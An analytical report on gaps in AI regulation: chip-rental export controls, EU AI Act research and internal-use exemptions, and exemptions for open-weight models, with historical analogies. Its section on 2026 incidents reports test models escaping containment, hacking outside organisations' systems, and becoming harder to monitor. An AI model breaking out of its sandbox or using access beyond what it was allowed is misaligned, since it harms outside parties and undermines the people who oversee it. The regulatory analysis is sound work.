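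SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may instead train in China and run their finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). They would then need licensed H200s, Chinese chips or smuggled ones, so the rule would have moved training from a legal channel that American officials could partly see to several that they could see less well. It would also have achieved its aim of making training more expensive.

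### The first weeks

Suppliers have restricted rentals more than the rule required. Even before the rule appeared, Nvidia had told customers that they could rent no more than half their chips to Chinese companies. Citing CNBC, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that by 26 November some sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply cloud companies that would rent any capacity to Chinese firms. These sellers' refusals apply regardless of the rule's size limit or recommender exemption, so those two gaps may matter little, at least for new chips, until sellers become less nervous.

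Other parts of the trade have stalled too. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship existing orders, and banks put loans on hold, according to Nanos and colleagues. SemiAnalysis puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion, AIAIAI.FYI reports. That is about ten times the size of Tencent's deal, though some of this business may not have involved Chinese customers, and the delayed portion may still go ahead.

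Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed a surge in chips for sale to the rule, and one seller had told the company the same. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that, according to two other people, the chips, which included thousands of B300s, had been meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres are trying to attract American tenants, and rents for B300s fell about 7% in a month.

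This is better evidence of cause than anything available for 2025, because sellers gave the rule as their reason. It suggests that much of the planned renting depended on the scope limit and could not simply continue elsewhere under a new description. But Nvidia's own limit came before the rule, and companies had known since August that a rule was possible, so they may have already made some of the decisions attributed to it.

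Nobody yet knows what Chinese developers will do without the chips. Data centres have until February to obtain licences for their existing Chinese customers, so much of the old training could still be under way. A rise in black-market prices would suggest that some developers had turned to smuggled chips. A reporter found B300 servers still on offer in Shenzhen after the rule took effect, but that market existed before the rule, and one offer is weak evidence of how much is being sold. More leases by Chinese companies in the United States, or more large models trained on Chinese chips, would suggest that developers had turned to those alternatives.

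China has threatened countermeasures. If it restricted Nvidia's remaining legal sales or the materials chip makers need, closing the gap would impose costs well beyond the data centres that lost customers.

### The case for leaving renting alone

Some American officials and analysts thought the option to rent computing abroad was worth keeping. This gap in the export controls lasted four years. Tan suggests that the US government may have tolerated it for visibility, bargaining power and market share, which is the most sympathetic explanation.

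When a Chinese company trains on American chips in Malaysia, the company it rents from, and often an American supplier, can learn something about what it is doing, which would not happen if it used its own Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. But before November 2026, no American rule required foreign data centre owners to report their Chinese customers. Much of what the public knows came from journalists, whose work is no substitute for official supervision. A reporting requirement could have provided this information without requiring a licence, but the government never imposed one.

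Rented chips are also easier to take away than chips already in China. In a crisis, the United States could press a Malaysian data center operator to cut off its customers overnight. This advantage shrinks with each completed training run, because the customer keeps the model, and if it has released the weights, anyone who downloaded them keeps the model too.

The market-share argument looks weak for now. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the day after the rule's release that demand for the company's products far exceeded supply and that she expected results to stay strong. If she is right, Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else, and the modest fall in rents is consistent with that. The argument would be stronger in a slump, when Nvidia might not find another buyer to replace a lost Chinese customer.

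Defenders of the rental exemption worry more about the long run. Developers write software for the chips they use, and Nvidia's position depends partly on how much of the world's AI software is written for its hardware. Chinese companies that lose access to Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's work, and they may later sell the result abroad. But Beijing was already telling companies to buy Chinese chips while renting was legal, so the new rule may speed up a change the Chinese government had chosen for its own reasons. Chinese factories also can't yet make enough advanced chips to replace all the Nvidia ones.

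### What happened with satellites

The American satellite industry is the classic cautionary example of lost markets. During the 1990s, the Commerce Department came to license most exports of commercial communications satellites. After two American companies, Hughes and Loral, helped Chinese engineers understand failed rocket launches, Congress moved satellites to the State Department's munitions list, and stricter licensing began in March 1999.

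American manufacturers' share of commercial satellite sales then fell, and they blamed the controls. A satellite built in Europe needed American permission if it contained even one controlled American part. The French manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by designing a satellite without such parts and selling it to Chinese customers. Congress eventually let the government loosen the rules, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014. The ban on exports to China remained.

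The French satellite is direct evidence that American companies lost some business because of the controls. Their contribution to the wider decline is disputed. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s reduced orders just after the change, and European manufacturers were merging and improving. Buyers worldwide also ordered only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could change a country's share.

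Morrison Foerster describes a similar "see-through" provision in the November 2026 rule, under which advanced American chips remain subject to the rule inside a foreign-made product, no matter how small a part of it they are. A data centre operator in Malaysia that wants to serve large Chinese customers without seeking US approval would have to avoid those chips, much as the French had to avoid American parts in their satellite.

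Huawei is the most likely supplier, but it is in a worse position than the French were. It has trouble making enough chips for China alone. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips anywhere could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A company renting out computing could therefore still violate those older controls if it switched to Huawei's chips to avoid the new rule.

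## Research and testing exemptions, and models used inside companies

The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing, and most of its duties begin when a supplier places a product on the market or puts it into service. Lawyers disagree about whether this leaves out models that a company uses only internally. If it does, a developer may be able to avoid most of the Act's duties by keeping its model in-house, whereas a Chinese developer that wanted to avoid American chip controls had to find a data centre abroad. The disagreement became urgent in 2026, when several AI models under test broke into outside organisations' computer systems.

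### What the AI Act covers and exempts

Article 2(1) sets out whom the Act applies to. Clause (a) covers providers, who develop AI and supply it under their own name. Wherever they are based, the Act applies to them if they place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or put an AI system into service in the EU. Clause (b) covers deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority, if they are in the EU. Clause (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

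A model here means the trained network, while a system adds other parts, such as an interface or access to software tools. Clause (a) mentions "putting into service" only for systems, and much of the argument about internal use depends on this.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds specifically for scientific research and development and uses for that "sole purpose". The model that Google DeepMind helped build to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies would probably qualify. A general-purpose chatbot would not, even if a chemist used it to plan experiments.

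Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The work need not be scientific, so a company can use the exemption while developing a commercial product. The finished product must comply once the company supplies it. Other EU laws, such as those on data protection, apply throughout.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. For example, a company that tests applicant-ranking software on real job applicants must either meet the Act's conditions for such tests, which include drawing up a plan, or work in a regulatory sandbox, where public authorities supervise the experiment.

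General-purpose models may also have their own exemption. The definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before market release. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, suggest that this exception, rather than the two in Article 2, may apply to such models. If so, a general-purpose model still being tested might not legally count as one.

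### Whether the Act covers internal use

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives four arguments that the Act covers internal deployment and three that it does not, or covers it only partly. Each of the four arguments for coverage is based on different words in Article 2(1). Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

| Words in Article 2(1) | How they could cover internal use | Weak point |
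|---|---|---|
| "Putting into service" a system | The definition includes supply "for own use in the Union" | It is unclear what "in the Union" means for a system that runs abroad |
| "Placing on the market" | Supply "in the course of a commercial activity" could include supply to a company's own staff | This stretches the ordinary meaning and leaves little difference from putting into service |
| Deployers in the EU | Staff in an EU office may use the system | The clause does not apply if only staff elsewhere use it |
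| Output "used in the Union" | Staff in the EU may use research results that a system abroad has produced | The company could keep the results out of its EU offices |

The argument from "own use" is the strongest because it relies only on the Act's definition. But all four arguments require some connection with the EU. An American developer could perhaps break that connection by withholding its internal systems and their results from staff in Europe. This would cost much less than moving a laboratory, though there is no public evidence that any developer has done it.

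The most serious objection is that clause (a) covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, and a company that uses such a model only internally has arguably not done so. Pistillo's reply relies on recital 97. A model usually needs tools and permissions to be useful inside a company, for example to read the company's code and run experiments. Adding these makes the model part of a system, which the company puts into service when its staff start to use it. Under the recital, the model then counts as placed on the market too.

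Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would then cover a narrow internal system that screens job applicants but not the company's most capable general-purpose model, which could do far more damage.

The reply is persuasive, but a court could reject it, because recitals help courts interpret a law without being binding. Pistillo uses this point elsewhere to argue against a broad reading of recital 109 that would exempt any model used for scientific research. He could answer that recital 97 only clarifies an article, whereas the broad reading of recital 109 would contradict one, but a court might not see the difference so clearly.

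Recital 97 also says that the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts a company's invoices would probably meet this test. A model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot is a harder case. The company could argue that the model is not essential because programmers used to do the same work. That argument gets weaker as the model does more of the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code.

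Another objection is that AI companies could claim the exemption for scientific research when they use their best models to help design the next ones, as they increasingly do. Pistillo thinks most of this work is product development, which recital 25 treats separately. The Act defines neither term, so he borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which exempts scientific research from some duties if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, exempt AI research would be small, contained and not aimed at improving a product.

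Under this test, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive in order to study deception. It would not cover an internal system that finds ways to use chips more efficiently. Pistillo acknowledges limits to the analogy. Some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, so size is a poor guide. Purpose is also uncertain, because a new training method that starts as basic research may end up in next year's product.

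The last objection is that Article 2(8) exempts everything before release. Pistillo answers that the exemption ends when the company puts a system into service, even if only internally. On his reading, the exemption covers training and early experiments but not routine use by staff, though no court has ruled on any of these questions.

### What regulators can find out

Even if Pistillo is right about the law, a regulator cannot apply it to an internal model without knowing that the model exists. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) look for weaknesses in the EU's rules, two American state laws and a bill in the US Congress. They rely on Pistillo for much of their reading of the AI Act, so their agreement with him is not independent support.

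They find that each set of rules is partly unclear about which internal uses it covers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill two senators introduced in September 2025, forbids developers from deploying an advanced system that has not met the bill's requirements. It defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban does not apply to systems the developer keeps in-house. California requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, but it does not define the "extensive" use that requires a review.

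Kwon and Casper also point out that internal systems change constantly. A company has to keep each version of a model it sells fairly stable for customers, but it can retrain an internal model every day. If it assesses an internal system in January and makes small changes throughout February, the system may be able to do much more by March, even though no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires an update when capabilities change materially, but the developer judges what is material.

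The most serious gap is that almost nobody outside a company learns about its internal models unless the company chooses to tell them. When a company sells a model, by contrast, customers, journalists and rivals all learn something about it. The federal bill would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which developer to ask. In the EU, the detailed report on a model's capabilities and risks is due when the developer places the model on the market. Before that, the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, mostly sees a general description of the developer's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents.

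China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, exempt internal use more clearly. They do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering a service to the public in mainland China, so a company there does not have to argue about whether internal use counts as putting a system into service. The measures deal largely with the content AI services provide to the public, so the exemption suits them better than it would suit a law about loss of control.

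Internal models may also be more dangerous than the versions on sale. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let these models change code or start training runs. But the users are employees the company knows, which limits some kinds of misuse.

One possible remedy is to base duties on what a system does, such as whether it does work the company depends on, rather than on whether the company calls it research. Regulators would then have to trust companies' own descriptions of what their systems do. A limit on the total computing power an internal model uses would be easier to check, but it could catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

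### Lawful ways to avoid the Act

Yew and colleagues group the possible forms of avoision under the AI Act by whether a company tries to stay outside the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption or get into a less strict category.

To stay outside the Act's scope, a company could run its AI abroad and have a person there turn the output into a decision about someone in the EU. It could then argue that a human judgement, not an AI output, had reached the EU. It could also pass the output through ordinary rule-based software, which the Act doesn't count as AI. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI washing", since companies more often exaggerate how much AI they use.

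A company could use the research exemption by restructuring commercial work as research and development. Article 2(6) does not clearly exclude commercial laboratories from the exemption or require anyone to publish results. A company could therefore keep its findings secret or patent them to deter competitors, and comply with the Act only when it begins selling something. It might also ignore the movement of data and models from its research teams to its product teams, which would be hard to detect because the same people sometimes do both jobs. Companies could use the exemption for open-source systems in similar ways.

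A company that uses the category methods is still covered by the Act but has fewer duties. For example, AI systems for certain uses in education count as high-risk, but a company could market the same technology as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools.

Yew and colleagues included only conduct that is lawful, contrary to the Act's purpose and financially worthwhile. Their list shows what a company might gain from doing, but they had little evidence that any company was doing it. Courts may also reject some of the methods. In American patent cases, several defendants claimed that their use of a patented invention was experimental, but the courts rejected this defence because the work also served the defendants' business.

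### Research whaling in court

Japan's whaling programme, which Yew and colleagues cite as a precedent, went before an international court. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a government may issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The International Whaling Commission later adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan stopped commercial whaling in the Antarctic in 1987 and began a research programme there the next season. It sold the meat, which the convention allowed.

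Australia sued, and in March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's second Antarctic whaling programme did not qualify for research permits. The court examined whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for its stated scientific aims, and did not try to establish what Japanese officials wanted.

Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. It killed far fewer minke whales than planned in most years, only 18 fin whales over seven seasons and no humpbacks, yet it did not revise the research plan. It had also given little thought to non-lethal methods. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme but could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from it. The court accepted that the work involved science but found that the number of whales killed was not reasonable for the programme's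 aims.

This is stronger evidence of relabelling than anything available for AI, because hunting continued in the same waters under a new legal category immediately after the old one closed. The research programmes still killed far fewer whales than commercial fleets had, so leakage was well below 100%. The exemption remained in force after the ruling, and Japan redesigned its programme and returned to the Antarctic in late 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the whaling commission, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. This suggests that Japan cared more about whaling than about the research, although by leaving it also lost the right to issue research permits under the convention.

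A court could examine an AI company's research claim in a similar way. If the company gave a system to 50,000 employees as an experiment, a judge could ask why the experiment needed so many people and what the company had learned. The AI Act's wording is also stricter than the whaling convention's. Japan could sell whale meat without automatically losing its exemption, whereas a second, commercial purpose would disqualify an AI system under the "sole purpose" test. But the whaling ruling came more than 26 years after the research hunt began, and a company can hide an internal model more easily than the whalers could hide their ships.

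### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. A few days later, Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during testing, as Fortune (2026) reported. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

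The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, shortly after the first disclosures. It can now enforce duties that cover the risk of losing control of a model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission first used the powers that month to demand information from leading developers about security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

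In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the incidents because it judged the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

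In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Commission said that developers must assess and reduce an advanced model's risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, so on this view the duties apply long before release. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also covers a model's whole life.

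Some lawyers reply that, because of the research exemption, the Act does not apply to testing. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions", because the Act is product legislation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the office has these powers but needs more support to use them.

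The two sides may be talking about different models. Pistillo separates whether the Act covers a model from when the duties for a covered model begin. Suppose a company tests two models in July, releases one in October and abandons the other. The released model is clearly covered, and the Act's duties plausibly apply to how the company tested it before release. The abandoned model never reached the market, so the company could argue that it was never covered. In July, nobody could have known which model would be released, and both could have done the same damage. The Commission's reading avoids this problem but fits awkwardly with the definition in Article 3(63).

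Lawyers could also argue over whether the incidents were tests in real-world conditions, which the exemption doesn't cover. The models did affect real systems, but the Act's definition describes testing a system for its intended purpose outside a simulated environment, and these companies had apparently meant to keep their tests contained. If an accident doesn't count as real-world testing, a company with poor containment could keep an exemption that a company openly testing on real systems would lose.

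The Commission has already treated the Act as covering at least one accident during testing. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to submit a required report about an incident in May, in which models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources, who said that the investigations could begin that month or slip to January, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

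The AI Office can also restrict or recall a model, but that has little effect if nobody outside the company can use it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer could say it had shut the model down and switched to another. He suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until a developer has fixed their safety problems. Requests for information are easier to enforce, since a company can be fined just for refusing one, as a lawyer told The Next Web.

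### Whether the exemption moved anything

The 2026 incidents show that a company's testing, which may be exempt, can harm people outside the company, but they are not evidence that the exemption led to the testing. AI companies would test their models before release under any law, because they need to know what the models can do. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. Repealing the research exemption would therefore not have stopped such tests, though it might have forced the companies to contain them better.

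A more plausible form of migration is that companies keep models internal for longer because release brings legal duties. Kwon and Casper expect companies to arrange their work to preserve the advantages of internal use, and they warn that the most capable systems may stay internal if oversight concentrates on release. No published study seems to have tested this prediction.

Companies were keeping models internal for long periods before the Act. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force. A similar delay in releasing a newer model would therefore not be evidence that the Act caused the delay. Delays might also grow because safety testing has become harder, a company lacks the chips to serve millions of customers, or a model is more valuable when kept secret and used for the company's own research.

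Delaying a release to avoid the Act would seldom make financial sense. A company that releases a model three months late still has to comply at that point, and in the meantime it loses sales and may fall behind its competitors. It avoids the cost of compliance only if it never releases the model in the EU. The estimate of up to €400,000 for compliance is for AI systems and may be too low for a frontier model, but it is small compared with what a leading model earns.

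The Act could prolong internal use of a model even if no one is trying to avoid the law. If a required assessment takes two months and staff use the model while they wait, the law has added two months of internal deployment. Whether this adds risk depends on what happens during those months. On Pistillo's reading, the Act covers the model from the day staff start to use it, so the model would not be exempt during the delay. On the opposite reading, the Act does not cover this internal use, so an assessment intended to make release safer would also extend the time the model is used without oversight under the Act.

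In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack, and asked them to use it to secure their software. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the decision as responsible, but the timing supports its account over the explanation that it was avoiding regulation. In June it released a model of the same class to the public with additional safeguards. The EU's duties for such models had not changed in between, so they can't easily explain why Anthropic restricted one model in April and released the other in June.

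Organisations outside Anthropic were using Mythos, so it was also not a purely internal model. Restricting access still made supervision harder. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share the model. A company can therefore leave regulators poorly informed without intending to avoid them.

Researchers could test for delays if they knew when each model finished training, when staff began to use it and when customers first got it. They could compare the delays before and after August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Delays that affected only European customers would point to EU law more clearly than delays everywhere. But developers rarely publish the dates of internal use, and California's regular summaries of internal risks are confidential.

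### The complaint that the exemption is too narrow

Many academic researchers worry instead that the research exemptions are too narrow. Wernick and Meding argue that the exemptions do not cover publishing the models and code behind a paper, which is a normal part of researchers' work. Major machine-learning conferences encourage it so that others can check the results.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a researcher puts into service, but it does not mention placing them on the market. A researcher who uploads a model for anyone to download may be placing it on the market, even if the download is free. Article 2(8) doesn't help either, because it stops applying once a system or model is placed on the market. A university team that shares a system for assessing job applicants could therefore take on the duties of a commercial supplier, such as managing the system's risks and keeping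 technical records for as long as it exists. The open-source exemption would not protect the team, because it excludes high-risk systems.

The strongest reply is that supply must take place "in the course of a commercial activity" to count as making a product available on the market. EU guidance on product law excludes occasional supply by charities and hobbyists, and academic publishing looks similar. Wernick and Meding disagree, because many high-risk uses are in public services and they think a definition that left out non-commercial bodies would defeat much of the Act's purpose. They also note that non-profit organisations can act commercially under the same guidance. Their reading is possible, but it stretches the word "commercial" a long way. The Commission has also said that the Act does not apply to research before a product is marketed or in operation.

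The practical danger to academics also seems small so far. Fines under the Act can reach €35 million, but Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to prioritise research organisations. They expect the harm to come from cautious university lawyers advising against publication. They estimate a more than 50% chance that the Act will influence research, based partly on how the EU's data protection law affected medical research. This is an informed guess, and they give no count of papers or models that researchers have withheld.

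Until the law is clearer, Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers publish only a model's weights rather than a complete system, or state that a release is for scientific research only. Neither step is certain to work, and a general-purpose model could lose its open-source status if its use is restricted to research. They would like the Commission to say when academic publishing falls under the Act, without letting companies use the answer to avoid their duties. In its 2025 proposal to simplify the Act, the Commission recognised that both research exemptions needed guidance, though mainly because of medical AI.

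Complaints that the exemption is too wide and complaints that it is too narrow have the same cause: the Act's duties depend more on whether a model is released than on how dangerous it is. A company that keeps a powerful model secret can reasonably argue that it is exempt, while a university that publishes a much weaker one may not be. If this difference affects where development happens, it could move work out of public view, where other researchers would be less likely to find a model's faults.

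## Exemptions for openly released models

The AI Act's exemptions for research and testing apply while a developer keeps a model to itself. Other exemptions reward developers who publish a model's weights. For example, the testing framework that the US government drew up in August 2026 reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access over a network.

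### Why openness attracts exemptions

Anyone can test an open model, so legislators may see less need for its developer to file documents about it. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Meta, Microsoft and 22 other organisations also signed, makes this case, arguing that a broad community of researchers can find an open model's vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The argument works better for ordinary software, because programmers can read its source code, whereas reading the billions of numbers in a model's weights reveals little about what the model will do. Researchers can still learn a lot by running the model, including through experiments that a company might block on its own servers.

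In the United States, requiring permission to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. People publish and share them as they do source code, but hardly anyone reads them to learn what the author thinks. Either way, Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights.

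An open model also has no single seller. A thousand companies may run their own copies, and the developer may earn nothing from any of them. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, points out that the developer can't monitor what people do with those copies, so it could not fulfill a duty to supervise users.

These features also make mistakes hard to correct. If a closed model turns out to be good at writing malware, its developer can block accounts, add a filter or switch the model off. Nvidia and the other signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Users can remove an open model's safeguards with minimal effort, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*. A corrected version helps only people who install it, and anyone who wants to misuse the model will keep the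 old one.

Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous ability 30 days after release. The developer can shut down a closed model that day, but copies of an open model may stay useful for two years after release. A test that revealed the ability before release would then have prevented about 24 times as many days of possible misuse for the open model as for the closed one.

### Encryption in the 1990s

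US export controls have long exempted most software published without restrictions on further distribution. In the 1990s the government refused to extend this exemption to encryption software, which it classified as a munition until the end of 1996. Companies could usually export encryption only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion combinations. In January 1997 a student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

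Printed books remained exempt from US export controls on encryption software, so supporters of PGP, an American program for encrypting email, printed thousands of pages of its source code, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them into computers. This was almost pure relabelling, because the same code needed an export licence on a disk but not on paper.

Some development also moved abroad. In January 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, opened a subsidiary in Brisbane and hired two Australian programmers to write strong encryption that it could sell worldwide. That year, researchers at George Washington University counted about 800 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The Brisbane office is good evidence of relocation, but the product count is weaker evidence because programmers in those countries would have written some encryption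 whatever the American rules were.

In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech, though the court then agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its export rules. It let companies export most encryption products after a review, and it exempted published source code as long as the author notified the government.

Nvidia and the other signatories warn that premature restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas", and RSA's move partly supports them. But a few programmers with ordinary computers can write encryption software, while a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, so American developers would find it much harder to relocate today. Their customers could more easily switch to an open model that a foreign developer has already published.

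### Rules on open models

| Rule | What an open release avoids | What happens if the model is highly capable |
|---|---|---|
| US Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The exemption continues |
| AI Act, Article 2(12) | Duties for most AI systems | The exemption continues unless the system's use brings it back under the Act |
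| AI Act, Article 53(2) | Two documentation duties for general-purpose models | The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk |
| US framework, August 2026 (unpublished) | Voluntary testing before release | The exemption reportedly continued at first, but officials considered ending it at the frontier |

The Diffusion Rule, which also set chip quotas, would have been the first American control on model weights. BIS exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting it would do little if anyone could download a better model. Releasing a more powerful open model could therefore have exempted more closed models too. The government never enforced the rule, so nobody knows whether any company would have published weights to avoid it.

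The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models similarly exempts developers that sign it from meeting its security standards for a model if a more capable one is available for download.

Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and from supplying information to companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and a description of the model's architecture and use.

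The EU AI Act's exemption reduces paperwork for developers of open models, but it ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model, including testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

The Act provides less protection once somebody modifies an open model. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing safeguards takes far less computing power than that. The AI Office could order the original developer to withdraw the model, but that would not delete copies on other people's computers.

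Under the guidelines, a developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, requires users to buy support or other services, or collects personal data in return for access, except for purposes such as security. It may still sell services if people can use the model without them. Restrictive licences also disqualify a model, for example if they forbid commercial use or set special terms for companies with many users. Meta's licences for its Llama models have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission, so those models would not qualify.

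### Models that are less open than they sound

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) assessed more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation and licensing. They found that many supposedly open-source models were open-weight at best, and concluded that many developers withheld information about training data to evade scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny.

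The finding about labels is solid because anyone can check what a company has published. The motive is harder to establish. Meta was already calling Llama 2 open source in July 2023, before EU legislators had agreed on the final exemption, and the label also appeals to programmers and customers. Companies also have other reasons to hide their training data, such as competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

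The AI Act doesn't require developers to publish their training data or code to qualify for the exemption. A model can therefore be lawfully exempt without meeting what many researchers mean by open source. Leaving out the data weakens one argument for the exemption, because outsiders can't fully inspect how a model came to behave as it does without it.

### The American system of 2026

President Trump planned to sign a broader order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model before the developer could release it to other trusted partners. The version he signed on 2 June gave it up to 30 days (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation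 and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

President Trump's executive order on AI cybersecurity relies on classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). It gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order requires no licence to release a model.

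Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used compulsion anyway when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The models returned on 1 July. Treating access to a hosted model as an export is also in tension with BIS's old position that selling computing power over a network is not an export.

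The government could make these models unavailable with a single letter because Anthropic controlled the only copies. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the government could not have retrieved them, and the exemption for published information would probably have protected the release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a closed model for testing has reason to worry about the possible consequences of refusing.

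Officials presented the framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so what is publicly known about it comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) describes the covered models as closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. The framework would probably cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. During the review, a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it.

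Officials also told the companies that they would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). They may have meant this to be temporary. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that extending the tests to open models was under consideration. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models in testing once they reached the frontier.

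CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and nobody outside the process seems to know whether it keeps the exemption. This makes the exemption a poor basis for a business plan, because a developer might spend a year preparing an open release and then find that the exemption had gone.

### Whether developers moved

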